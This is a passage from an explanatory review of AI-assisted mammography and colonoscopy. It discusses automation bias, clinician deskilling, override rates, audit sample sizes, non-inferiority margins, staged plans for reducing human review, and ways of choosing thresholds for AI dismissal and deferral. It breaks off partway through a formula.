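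Clinicians can also reject most false alarms while keeping some correct ones. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, an AI system flagged 2,606 of 28,811 examinations for additional review after double reading. Reviewers dismissed about 97% of the flagged examinations and recalled 70 more women, 24 of whom had cancer. Follow-up would be needed to know how many other cancers they dismissed.

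In MASAI, radiologists using AI had higher sensitivity than two radiologists without it, so any automation bias did not outweigh the benefit. Conti and colleagues note that the MASAI radiologists read each mammogram before turning on the AI's marks, which may have reduced this bias. The result may not apply to a service that shows the marks from the start.

### Detection without AI after routine use

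Clinicians who get used to AI may become worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre.

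| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) and remained so after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

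Other changes at the same time may also explain the decline in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 over periods of similar length. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. The researchers could not check whether doctors hurried because they had no data on how long each inspection took. The decline was also largest at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, a pattern that chance variation alone would tend to produce.

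Detection was also lower than before in examinations with AI, although that difference was not statistically significant. This is hard to explain by deskilling alone, because if doctors had only become worse at working without AI, detection with it should have been at least as high as before. Something that affected all examinations, such as the change in patients, would explain both declines.

A lapse in attention on days without AI seems a more plausible explanation than a loss of skill, and it might be easier to reverse. Budzyń and colleagues argue that skills acquired over an average of 27.6 years were unlikely to change for unrelated reasons in a few months, but the same reasoning makes it unlikely that the doctors lost those skills to AI so quickly. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per examination was almost unchanged.

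Many trials compare doctors using AI with the same doctors working without it. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, such trials will exaggerate its benefit.

In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors were redirecting their effort rather than simply losing skill. A doctor who expects the AI to spot growths may concentrate on inspecting the whole bowel and deciding what to remove. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this shift unsafe only if the service doesn't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues call their study "hypothesis-generating".

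A longer study found no decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, reports that Okumura and colleagues compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies over three years. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas became better at it even without AI, while the others neither improved nor got worse. However, the study covered only one centre, and its team included developers of the AI system. Because a short study found a decline and this longer one did not, a service should not assume that its clinicians will either lose or keep their skills. Breast screening readers who form their first opinion without seeing the AI's result at least continue to practise reading unaided.

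### Measuring the reviewers

A service can easily calculate from its own records how often clinicians change the AI's decision, but this override rate is difficult to interpret, as the two invented services in the table show. For simplicity, clinicians in both services never overrule a correct result.

| | Accurate AI, attentive clinicians | Less accurate AI, inattentive clinicians |
|---|---|---|
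| AI results checked | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| AI errors | 100 | 450 |
| Errors that clinicians correct | 90 | 90 |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Errors left | 10 | 360 |

The two services have the same override rate, but the second leaves 36 times as many errors uncorrected. A low rate can mean that the AI is rarely wrong or that clinicians rarely notice its errors. Sánchez proposes override rates as a safety indicator but acknowledges that no one has yet validated them for this purpose.

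The share of overrides that were right is somewhat informative. In the study by Warren and colleagues, arbitrators were right in 96% of the cases where they overruled an AI recall (2,307 of 2,400). However, roughly 88% of the AI's recalls were false, so arbitrators who rejected recalls at random would have been right about 88% of the time. In a live service, each of the 93 wrong decisions would also have counted as correct until someone diagnosed the cancer. By contrast, when a clinician recalls a woman whom the AI had cleared, further tests soon show whether the clinician was right. A service should therefore report the two kinds of override separately.

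In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recommends writing one line about every disagreement with the AI. He argues that after a year, the notes would show where the software fails in the department. They would not include AI errors that clinicians accepted, because only disagreements are recorded.

Pesapane also advises radiologists to notice when they are reading faster. Software can record reading times, and a reader who starts clearing unmarked mammograms in a few seconds deserves attention. AuntMinnie reports that in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the median reading time was 25 seconds when the AI marked nothing and 34 seconds when it marked four or more areas. Faster reading of unmarked cases could be a sensible use of time or a sign of automation bias, and reading time alone is not enough to tell which.

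A more direct test is to give clinicians cases with known answers. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes PERFORMS, a scheme that uses test sets of 60 cases and that the NHS already requires its breast screening readers to take part in. But readers know when they are taking a test. To find out how well they check the AI during ordinary work, a service could place old mammograms in the daily worklist without marking them as tests. It would need to include the earlier images that readers normally see and make sure no test result went to a patient.

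The choice of cases determines what the test measures. Cancers that the AI missed show how often clinicians catch its errors, while faint cancers that it found show how often they wrongly overrule it. Easy cancers that the AI found show little about either. Small samples also make the results imprecise. If a reader finds eight of 20 cancers that the AI missed, the 95% confidence interval for that reader's true detection rate is 19% to 64%, so a service would have to combine results from several readers or several years before drawing conclusions.

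The test cases can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Adding 20 cancers to 5,000 cases that the AI has called normal would raise the cancer rate from about one per 1,000 to about five. Readers who see cancers more often may search more carefully, which would be good for patients but would make the results look better than those of a service without test cases.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing clinicians separately with and without AI, and scheduling periods of work with the AI turned off. Cases with a known diagnosis work well for these audits. If clinicians find cancers when the AI's result is hidden but miss similar ones when it is shown, the result is probably influencing them. If they miss the cancers either way, the tumours may just be hard to see. If they find fewer cancers without AI over several years, on cases of similar difficulty, that would suggest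 they are losing skill.

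## How many checked cases are needed before review is reduced

The number of cases a service needs to check depends on the highest cancer rate it will accept among women whose mammograms its AI would have dismissed, and on how sure it wants to be that the true rate is no higher. Suppose it follows up 1,000 of these women. If the true rate were two cancers per 1,000, twice the rate among low-scoring screens in Norway, the service would still have about a 14% chance of finding no cancers.

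### The rule of three

If the cancer rate among dismissed cases is p, one case is free of cancer with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n dismissed cases include no cancers, the one-sided 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n. Here "95%" means that the method sets the limit too low at most 5% of the time.

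If clinicians check 1,000 cases that the AI dismissed and find no cancers, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of missed cancers is 3 per 1,000, which is 3 divided by the number of cases checked. Lowering that limit to 0.5 per 1,000 requires 6,000 dismissed cases with no cancers. For 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3, so the service needs about 9,200 cases.

Drug safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no events does not show that a drug is harmless, and recommends asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. Thoroughness matters a great deal in screening because the rule assumes that the service knows which of the 6,000 women have cancer. A clinician's second look is weaker evidence because it can miss cancers. If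 audit readers found only 10 of every 77 cancers, as the Norwegian radiologists did among low-scoring screens, the limit for all cancers after 6,000 readings that found none would be 3.8 per 1,000, not 0.5.

### When some cancers turn up

With 6,000 or more cases, at least one cancer is likely. The Clopper-Pearson exact limit applies the same reasoning to any number of cancers. It is the cancer rate at which a service would have only a 5% chance of finding that many cancers or fewer. For k cancers in n dismissed cases, the limit is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which a spreadsheet can calculate.

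The table shows what a limit of 0.5 per 1,000 requires. The last two columns give the chance that an AI system passes, meaning the service finds no more than the stated number of cancers.

| Cancers allowed | Upper limit | Dismissed cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1 per 1,000 | Chance of passing if it is 0.25 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 6,000 | 55% | 22% |
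| 1 | 4.7/n | 9,500 | 75% | 31% |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 15,500 | 93% | 46% |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 34,000 | Over 99% | 76% |

The minimum is 6,000 cases, but a service that plans for the minimum will reject many good systems. An AI system with a true miss rate of 0.1 per 1,000, a fifth of the permitted rate, would fail almost half the time. Allowing three missed cancers in 15,500 cases is a much fairer test and no more likely to pass a bad system.

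Checking more cases will not help a system pass if its true rate of missed cancers is above the permitted limit. The 80,483 low-scoring Norwegian screens included 77 cancers, or about 1 per 1,000, with an upper confidence limit of about 1.2. At that rate, the newer version of Transpara would fail a test with a permitted limit of 0.5 per 1,000, however many more screens researchers checked. If only the 10 cancers that radiologists found count, the upper confidence limit is 0.2 and it passes. The service therefore has to decide in advance which cancers count.

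Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, trained an AI system to dismiss mammograms and used the exact limit to judge it. On a Canadian test set of 4,797 examinations, 119 of them with cancer, the system dismissed 947 (19.74%). The upper limit on the cancer rate among the dismissed examinations was 7 per 1,000 at 99% confidence, which implies that the system missed one cancer. With only 947 dismissals, an observed rate of about 1 per 1,000 was compatible with a true rate as high as 7 per 1,000. Shafie and colleagues say that the limit does not guarantee future clinical safety.

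Their study also shows two ways to get the calculation wrong. The first is to count images instead of women. Each examination had four or five images, and the AI's results for images of the same woman tend to be right or wrong together, so counting them separately would make the limit look several times better than it is. The second is to test a threshold on the cases used to choose it. Shafie and colleagues chose each threshold on a fifth of the data, which contained about 30 cancers, and tested it on the rest. With conventional training, thresholds chosen to catch at least 98% or 95% of cancers fell short of both targets on the new cases. This is not surprising, since even catching all 30 cancers shows only that sensitivity is above about 90%.

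### How many cancers a sensitivity claim needs

Some services may prefer to set a minimum sensitivity, which here means the share of cancers that the AI leaves for a clinician to read. The calculation is the same, except that it includes only women with cancer. If the AI misses none of n cancers, the lower limit on its sensitivity is the value s at which sⁿ = 0.05. A lower limit of 95% therefore requires 59 cancers if none are missed, 93 if one is missed, and 124 if two are missed.

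At 7 cancers per 1,000 women, it takes about 8,400 women on average to include 59 cancers. A group of that size could easily have fewer by chance, and about 9,900 women would be needed for a 90% chance of reaching 59. The rarer the condition, the more patients are needed. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives an example of fractures on X-rays, in which 692 patients are enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points, because one patient in five has a fracture. With cancer at 7 per 1,000, the same precision would take nearly 20,000 women.

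A requirement for 95% sensitivity is not the same as a requirement for fewer than 0.5 cancers per 1,000 dismissed cases. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) gives a formula that connects them. If p is now the prevalence among all women screened, the share of women dismissed is:

(1 − p) × specificity + p × (1 − sensitivity)

Suppose the AI dismisses half of the healthy women and 5% of those with cancer. It then dismisses 49.7% of all women, so collecting 6,000 dismissed cases requires about 12,100 women. The cancer rate among the dismissed women is 0.7 per 1,000. An AI system with exactly 95% sensitivity therefore exceeds the limit of 0.5 per 1,000 and would need about 96.5% sensitivity to meet it. The fewer women the AI dismisses, the higher its sensitivity has to be, because the same number of missed cancers makes up a larger share of a smaller group.

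### Non-inferiority

Both requirements so far are absolute, but a service that changes its reading arrangement may also want to know how much worse, if at all, the new one is than the old one. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers set the largest acceptable worsening, called the margin, in advance. They conclude that the new arrangement is "no worse" only if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. The European Medicines Agency's guidance on drug trials specifies a two-sided 95% interval. A proposed replacement for that guidance, the agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), was open for comment until May 2026.

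This is a stricter test than finding "no significant difference". Suppose two readers find 40 of 50 cancers in one group of women, and one reader with AI finds 35 of 50 in another. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 7 percentage points in favour of one reader with AI to 27 points against. The trial is too small to show whether one reader with AI misses more cancers. A smaller trial would be even less likely to find a significant difference, so it would be more likely to pass if safety required only a non-significant result.

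An AI can be less specific than a human reader and still count as non-inferior. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI's specificity was 94.3% and the first reader's was 95.2%. The study included nearly 114,000 women without cancer, so chance cannot explain the gap, which amounts to about 1,000 extra false alarms. The AI was non-inferior because the margin was 5 percentage points.

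#### Choosing the margin

That 5-point margin on specificity would have allowed the false-alarm rate to roughly double, from the first reader's 4.8% to 9.8%, giving false alarms to about 5,700 more healthy women. The same margin on sensitivity would have allowed the AI to miss 100 more of the 2,001 cancers. These harms are very different, so each measure needs its own margin. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* also used 5 points for both.

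Other studies define the margin as a proportion. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, which covered 275,900 mammograms, the new arrangement had to achieve more than 90% of the old one's result. The paper cites earlier research on computer-aided detection that used the same 10% margin, but precedent is a weak reason for choosing a margin. If screening in England had missed 10% of the cancers it found in 2024/25, about 1,900 women would have gone undiagnosed.

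The protocol of a French trial of information leaflets and other decision aids, *Breast cancer*, gives two better criteria. The margin should be smaller than the benefit that earlier trials found for the existing practice, and smaller than the smallest difference that matters to patients. The 10% margin fails the first criterion. In the English data from Cooper and colleagues, the first reader alone had flagged 91.0% of the 9,656 cancers that double reading found (95% confidence interval 90.4% to 91.5%). The whole interval is above 90%, so removing the second reader and replacing them with nothing would count as non-inferior under this margin.

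A margin for reducing review should start from what the current reviewers contribute. If the second reader adds 9% to detection, a service that wants to keep at least two-thirds of that contribution must set the margin no higher than 3%. It should then estimate how many women's cancers could be missed within that margin and how much harm those misses would do. A slow-growing tumour found two years later may make little difference, while an aggressive one may become incurable. *Evidence-based sizing of non-inferiority trials using decision models* (Lansdorp-Vogelaar, Jagsi and colleagues, 2019) includes quality-adjusted life years, which combine length and quality of life, in the planning of non-inferiority trials.

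Many studies justify their margins much less thoroughly than this. *Evaluation of single-view contrast-enhanced mammography as novel reading strategy* justifies its 10-point margin by saying that a larger fall in sensitivity "was considered unacceptable", which restates what a margin is without giving a reason for choosing 10 points.

Halving the non-inferiority margin roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, which creates pressure to choose a wide margin. The MASAI trial, with nearly 106,000 women, had a margin of 20% for interval cancers, and the confidence interval for the ratio reached 1.18, just under the limit of 1.20.

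#### Why paired designs need fewer patients

In a paired design, both arrangements assess the same women, which removes the variation between patients. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* describes this as the preferred design wherever it is feasible and ethical. Cancers that both arrangements find, or both miss, don't show which is better, so the comparison depends on the cases where they disagree, which are usually few.

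Testing both methods on the same patients requires far fewer cases than testing each on a separate group. De Vries and colleagues planned GEMINI on the assumption that double reading and the main AI workflow would agree on 95% of cancers, which meant they needed 65 cancers for a 10% margin. They got 106. With two separate groups of women, they would have needed roughly 1,300 cancers in each, because the number of cancers in a group varies by chance and that variation is much larger than the effect of the reading. *Comparing biparametric to multiparametric MRI*, which gave each man both a short and a full prostate scan, needed 400 men for a margin of 5 points. Separate groups would have needed about 4,000 in total.

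Completed trials show the same contrast. According to Ciurescu and colleagues, the paired ScreenTrustCAD study estimated a detection ratio of 1.04 (interval 1.00 to 1.09) when AI replaced one radiologist and 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04) when AI worked alone. MASAI, which randomised women to separate groups, had a wider interval for detection, from 1.09 to 1.51.

A paired study can count the cancers each arrangement would have found, but it cannot show whether interval cancers rise under reduced review, because each woman receives only one course of care. That evidence can come only from women whose mammograms actually go through the reduced review.

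### What raises the numbers

The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials, but each subgroup needs its own sample. If a group makes up 5% of dismissed cases, a service needs 120,000 dismissed cases to get 6,000 from that group.

In the NHS study, the AI failed the non-inferiority test for sensitivity in two subgroups. Among women from the most deprived tenth of areas, its sensitivity was 7 percentage points higher than the first reader's, but there were so few cancers that the confidence interval ran from 10 points worse to 24 points better. Among women of mixed ethnicity, its sensitivity was 4.8 points lower, a difference of one cancer out of 21. Neither result shows whether the AI is safe for these women. Mixed-ethnicity women made up about 1% of the study, so collecting 6,000 dismissed cases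 from this group would require more than 600,000 dismissed cases in total.

Few services will see that many. They can pool data with other services, collect extra cases from small groups, or keep reading those women's mammograms until they have enough cases. The last option is the safest, but the group gets no benefit from faster reading in the meantime. Testing many subgroups also makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. If ten groups all had a true rate exactly at the limit, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed.

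#### Clustering by site

The formulas assume independent cases, but women screened at the same site share scanners, radiographers and settings, so if the AI fails on one woman's images, it is more likely to fail on another's from that site. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per site and ρ measures how alike cases at the same site are.

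Even a tiny ρ matters when m is large. Suppose six sites supply 1,000 dismissed cases each, and ρ is 0.0005. At this cancer rate, that means site rates typically differ from the average by as much as the average itself. The multiplier is 1.5, so the service needs 9,000 cases instead of 6,000. It can get them by adding three more sites of the same size. If it stays with the original six, it needs 12,000 cases in total, because each extra case from a site already in the sample adds less information. Variation this large is plausible, given the fourfold difference between makes of scanner in the Swiss study. The multiplier cannot correct for a make of scanner that is missing from the data.

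Readers form clusters as well. The NHS study allowed for this in its tests by grouping screens that the same person had read.

#### Repeated looks

If a service watches its results as they arrive and stops when they look good, it is more likely to pass a system by chance. Suppose it plans to pass the system if 6,000 cases contain no cancers, but it finds one. It extends the check to 9,500 cases, the number needed when there is one cancer, and finds a second. It then extends to 12,600, the number for two cancers, and after a third, to 15,500. Each of these four tests alone has a 5% chance of passing a system whose true rate is exactly 0.5 per 1,000. The chance that such a system passes at least one of them is about 11%, and it rises with each further test.

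The simplest remedy is to look at the results only once. If the service plans two looks, it can split the 5% between them, which raises the requirement to about 7,400 cases with no cancers at the first look, or 11,100 with at most one cancer at the second. Studies that test several outcomes have a similar problem. De Vries and colleagues fixed the order of the tests in advance and, once a workflow failed one, treated its remaining results as exploratory.

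A service can check for harm every day and stop if the system has already missed too many cancers. These checks don't make a bad system more likely to pass, but they will sometimes stop a good one. Sánchez describes the planned safety analysis of the MASAI trial, published after 80,033 women. The rise in detection was not yet significant, but there was no sign of a fall.

### Who should set the tolerable rate

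All these calculations assume a tolerable cancer rate, and 0.5 per 1,000 is only a convenient example. Statistics can show whether a system stays within the chosen rate, but not what that rate should be. The European Medicines Agency says that no rule for choosing a margin can cover every clinical situation.

In practice, whoever runs the study tends to set the margin. The trial's management group set the 5-point margin in the NHS study, and the French investigators agreed on theirs with doctors in the regional screening programme. Women had some influence on the research, though this is not the same as being asked how many missed cancers they would accept. A patient group advised the NHS study and had two members on its steering committee, and surveys of women and readers guided the design of GEMINI.

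A loose limit mostly benefits people who don't bear the risk. A developer can sell a system that dismisses more cases, and a hospital saves staff time, but the harm falls on the woman whose cancer is missed. This is a good reason for the body responsible for the national programme to set the limit, with women who attend screening taking part in the decision, and to publish it before anyone sees the results. Clinicians should advise on how much harm a delay does, though they also have an interest because the decision affects their jobs.

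The limit on missed cancers would be easier to discuss if the people deciding could see how much reading time it saves. Dismissing 50,000 mammograms saves 100,000 readings under double reading, or about 1,140 hours at the Norwegian average of 41 seconds. At 0.5 cancers per 1,000 that readers would have found, 25 cancers would be missed, and readers would have spent about 46 hours finding each one. The GEMINI panel that reviewed AI alarms spent two to three reader-hours per extra cancer. A programme that moved its readers to such work could find more cancers overall while missing some that it finds now. A programme that only cut reading hours would miss those cancers without finding others, so the same limit could be reasonable in the first programme and unacceptable in the second.

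### An illustrative staged plan

The plan below is an illustration, not a recommendation from any programme. It assumes that the AI classifies half of all mammograms as low risk, that the threshold for low risk was set beforehand using other cases, and that a public body has accepted a limit of 0.5 per 1,000 for cancers that double reading would find. Two readers review every mammogram not classified as low risk throughout the plan.

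| Stage | Who reads low-risk cases | Count | Most cancers allowed | Upper limit | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Silent running | Two readers | 15,500 low-risk cases | 3 found by double reading | 0.5 per 1,000 | At the fourth cancer, the attempt ends and review stays as it is |
| 2. Two readers to one | One reader, plus a second for a random half | 24,000 second readings | 1 found only by the second reader | 0.2 per 1,000 | At the second such cancer, every case gets two readers again |
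| 3. One reader to an audit sample | No one, except two readers for a random quarter | 15,500 audited cases | 3 found by the audit | 0.5 per 1,000 | At the fourth cancer, clinicians read every case again |

The first stage puts no one at risk. The system has about an 87% chance of passing if double reading finds cancers among low-risk cases as rarely as it did with the newer version of Transpara, and about a 14% chance if it finds them as often as it did with the older version.

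The second stage has a tighter limit because it removes only one of two readers and should not use up the whole allowance. Meeting that limit is realistic if the French results hold elsewhere. Second readers in France apparently found one cancer in about 42,600 low-risk mammograms, and at that rate the chance of passing is 89%. Readers should record their opinions before they see the AI's result.

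Harm becomes likely in the third stage. Auditing 15,500 cases requires dismissing 62,000, of which 46,500 go unread. Even at the newer Transpara's low rate, the unread cases would include about six cancers that double reading would have found. If the true rate were 1 per 1,000, readers would find the fourth cancer in the audit after about 16,000 dismissals on average. By then, about 12 other women would have had a cancer missed that readers could have seen. Auditing a larger share of dismissals would reach that point sooner but save less work. Once the stage is complete, the service can consider a smaller audit designed to detect later decline.

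None of these counts includes interval cancers, so the service should not begin the third stage until follow-up from the first two is complete. That follow-up alone would provide limited evidence. At the Norwegian rate, about 13 interval cancers would occur among the low-risk women in the first stage and 40 in the second. Even if the observed rates in the two stages were identical, the 95% confidence interval for their ratio would run from about 0.5 to 1.9, so a near-doubling would remain possible.

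The three stages need about 31,000, 96,000 and 124,000 women, or about 251,000 in total. NHS Grampian screened 17,421 women in just over seven months during GEMINI, so it would take nearly nine years to reach that total on its own. England screens about 251,000 women in six weeks or so. A national programme could therefore screen enough women quickly, and most of the time would then go to waiting for follow-up, but it would have to allow for differences between sites.

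A small service is also unlikely to keep everything constant for nine years. De Vries and colleagues paused changes to the mammography machines while GEMINI was running, because their earlier work suggested that such changes could affect the AI. If the AI itself changes, the count has to start again. For the first stage, a service that has kept its images and outcomes can run the new version on the old mammograms, as Larsen and colleagues did, and repeat the count within days instead of waiting for new patients.

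## Choosing which cases can skip review

Someone has to choose a threshold before a staged plan can test it. Under selective review, a service dismisses cases that score below the operating threshold and sends the rest to clinicians. Raising the threshold means clinicians read fewer cases but more cancers are missed.

### Moving a fixed threshold

The simplest method applies one threshold to everyone. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, using 114,229 mammograms from one American centre. The Mirai model had scored each mammogram from 0 to 1. Of the mammograms, 864 came from women who were diagnosed with cancer within a year, and radiologists had recalled 716 of those women at the original screen. The last column of the table compares each row with the one above.

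| Dismiss scores up to | Mammograms dismissed | Cancers dismissed | Of these, found by radiologists | False alarms avoided | Extra dismissals per extra radiologist-found cancer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 11,287 (10%) | 3 | 2 | 593 | 5,644 |
| 0.05 | 41,127 (36%) | 49 | 30 | 2,444 | 1,066 |
| 0.10 | 63,927 (56%) | 123 | 75 | 4,109 | 507 |
| 0.20 | 85,220 (75%) | 223 | 141 | 5,803 | 323 |
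| 0.40 | 102,576 (90%) | 392 | 269 | 7,529 | 136 |

Averages make a higher threshold look better than it is. At a threshold of 0.10, the service misses one cancer for every 852 cases dismissed, but among the extra cases dismissed by raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.10, it misses one for every 507. Reading those 507 cases would take about six hours at the Norwegian average of 41 seconds each. Raising the threshold also spares 37 healthy women a recall for each additional cancer missed.

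Maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity gives a threshold of 0.20, which would lose a fifth of the cancers that radiologists found. Bernstein and colleagues also consider 0.05, where they estimate no overall loss. That estimate assumes that radiologists with fewer mammograms to read would find some cancers they had previously missed. The mammograms left for them at 0.05 include 129 such cancers, and finding 30% of these would more than replace the 30 lost.

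Bernstein and colleagues chose 30% for illustration and say that the true figure is unknown. The 30% seems optimistic, because dismissing 36% of the mammograms raises the cancer rate among the rest only from 7.6 to 11.1 per 1,000. At 0.20, the AI dismisses 141 cancers that radiologists had found and leaves only 66 that they had missed, so no improvement in their reading could make up the loss. Even if radiologists found as many extra cancers as the AI dismissed, those cancers would be in different women.

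Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, propose judging these systems by expected utility, which requires explicit values for the possible outcomes. Bernstein and colleagues object that such values are hard to define and justify, but any choice of threshold implies them. A service that chooses a threshold of 0.05 because 0.10 would miss too many cancers is valuing the detection of one cancer above avoiding 507 readings and 37 false alarms.

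Older studies show why a service cannot simply copy another's workload target. In *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, dismissing the lowest-scoring 53% of mammograms would have missed seven cancers, or 10.3% of those found at screening. Ridley, in *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*, describes another Swedish simulation, with different software and a different sample, in which dismissing the lowest 60% would have missed none. A panel of radiologists judged six of the seven missed cancers to be clearly visible, so a low score does not mean that a tumour is hard for a person to see.

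Skipping review of low-scoring cases also looks less safe when interval cancers are included. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, the AI gave the lowest of its ten scores to 0.3% of screen-detected cancers but 7.5% of interval cancers.

### Why a raw score is not a probability

In the American data, Mirai's scores were much higher than the actual cancer rates, so a score of 0.20 did not mean a 20% chance of cancer. Of the 14,543 mammograms with scores between 0.15 and 0.25, 93 (0.6%) had cancer. Of the 320 with scores above 0.80, 97 (30%) did.

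Training can cause this kind of mismatch. Developers often train a system on a much higher share of cancers than it will meet in practice, because otherwise it would see very few examples. Shafie and colleagues trained TRUST on batches in which a quarter of the images showed cancer, and for this reason they do not treat its scores as probabilities. If the scores are accurate for the training mix, a service can convert them:

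true odds = odds implied by the score × (odds of cancer in the clinic ÷ odds of cancer in training)

A score of 0.5 implies odds of 1. If 0.7% of women in the clinic have cancer, the true odds are 1 × (0.00705 ÷ 0.333) = 0.021, which is a chance of about 2%.

Rescaling a model's stated confidence to match observed cancer rates can considerably change how many cases specialists must review. *ConfTriage* (2026) describes a system in which a language model assesses lung nodules and refers doubtful ones to a specialist. At a threshold of 0.28, rescaling raised the share of cases the model decided itself from 65% to 77%, with almost no change in accuracy.

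A service can use a fixed threshold without knowing the probabilities, but it needs to know how many cancers score below the threshold. It can learn this only from cases with known outcomes.

### Choosing on one set and testing on another

Suppose a service has 30 cancers with known scores and wants the AI to dismiss at most 2% of cancers. Missing even one of the 30 would exceed that limit, so the service sets the threshold just below the score of the lowest-scoring cancer. The AI's sensitivity on these cases is then 100%.

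However, a new cancer's score is equally likely to fall into any of the 31 gaps above, below and between the 30 known scores. One of those gaps is below the threshold, so the AI will dismiss an average of 1 in 31 new cancers (3.2%). The service would find this out only by testing the threshold on other cases.

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) set a threshold at which their AI matched the radiologists' sensitivity on one set of German mammograms. When they tested the AI at two new screening sites, its sensitivity was 84.6%, compared with 87.2% for the radiologists there.

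### Decision referral

The same AI did better when it handled only the cases it was confident about. This method, decision referral, uses two thresholds. The AI classifies mammograms that score below the lower threshold as normal, and a radiologist reads the rest without seeing the AI's result. If the radiologist then clears a mammogram that scored above the upper threshold, the software shows a warning, called the safety net.

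The table gives results for 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal mammograms from the two new sites. The first two columns show the targets that Leibig and colleagues used to set the thresholds on earlier cases.

| Cancers kept above the lower threshold | Healthy women below the upper threshold | Share the AI handles as normal | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | – | 0% | 87.2% | 93.4% |
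| 95% | 99% | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| 97% | 98% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 99% | 99% | 44.5% | 89.6% | 94.0% |
| 99% | 95% | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

Lowering the upper threshold finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms. Raising the lower threshold leaves fewer cases for the radiologist to read. With the 97% and 98% targets, the radiologist and AI together found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the radiologist alone, although the AI alone did worse than the radiologist on both measures.

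The gain in sensitivity comes from the safety net and is less certain than the loss from dismissal. The simulation assumes that radiologists accept every warning, whereas the NHS arbitrators overruled some correct ones. Leibig and colleagues propose guarding against wrong dismissals by showing radiologists a prefilled normal report, which would preserve some protection but save less time. Decision referral has since gone into live use in PRAIM, where the AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*).

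The study also counted only cancers found at screening, so 100% sensitivity means detecting every cancer that double reading detected. Vara (2026), the company that developed the system and funded the study, describes another simulation that included 2,396 interval cancers. The screening programme's sensitivity was 59.7% without AI. Decision referral raised it by 3.9 percentage points while the AI classified about half the mammograms as normal for each radiologist.

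An AI system can also estimate its uncertainty separately from its cancer score. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study of 41,469 examinations, in which researchers set the thresholds on half the data and tested them on the rest. The AI decided 38% of cases alone, including some recalls, and two radiologists read the others. The cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7 under ordinary double reading, and the recall rate was almost unchanged.

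Sending uncertain cases to clinicians helps only if clinicians can read them accurately. In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Sarah Verboom, who led the Dutch study, told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was unsure about.

### Learned deferral

Learned deferral estimates when the clinician would do better than the AI. The best-known example is CoDoC, which Google researchers and their colleagues published in 2023. It learns from the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. It doesn't need the image, so a hospital can add it to an AI product without altering the product.

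Suppose the AI would call a case with score z normal. Deferring such cases to clinicians finds some cancers the AI would miss but also causes some false alarms. In simplified form, CoDoC calculates:

advantage of deferring at z = λ × a(z) − (1 − λ) × b(z)

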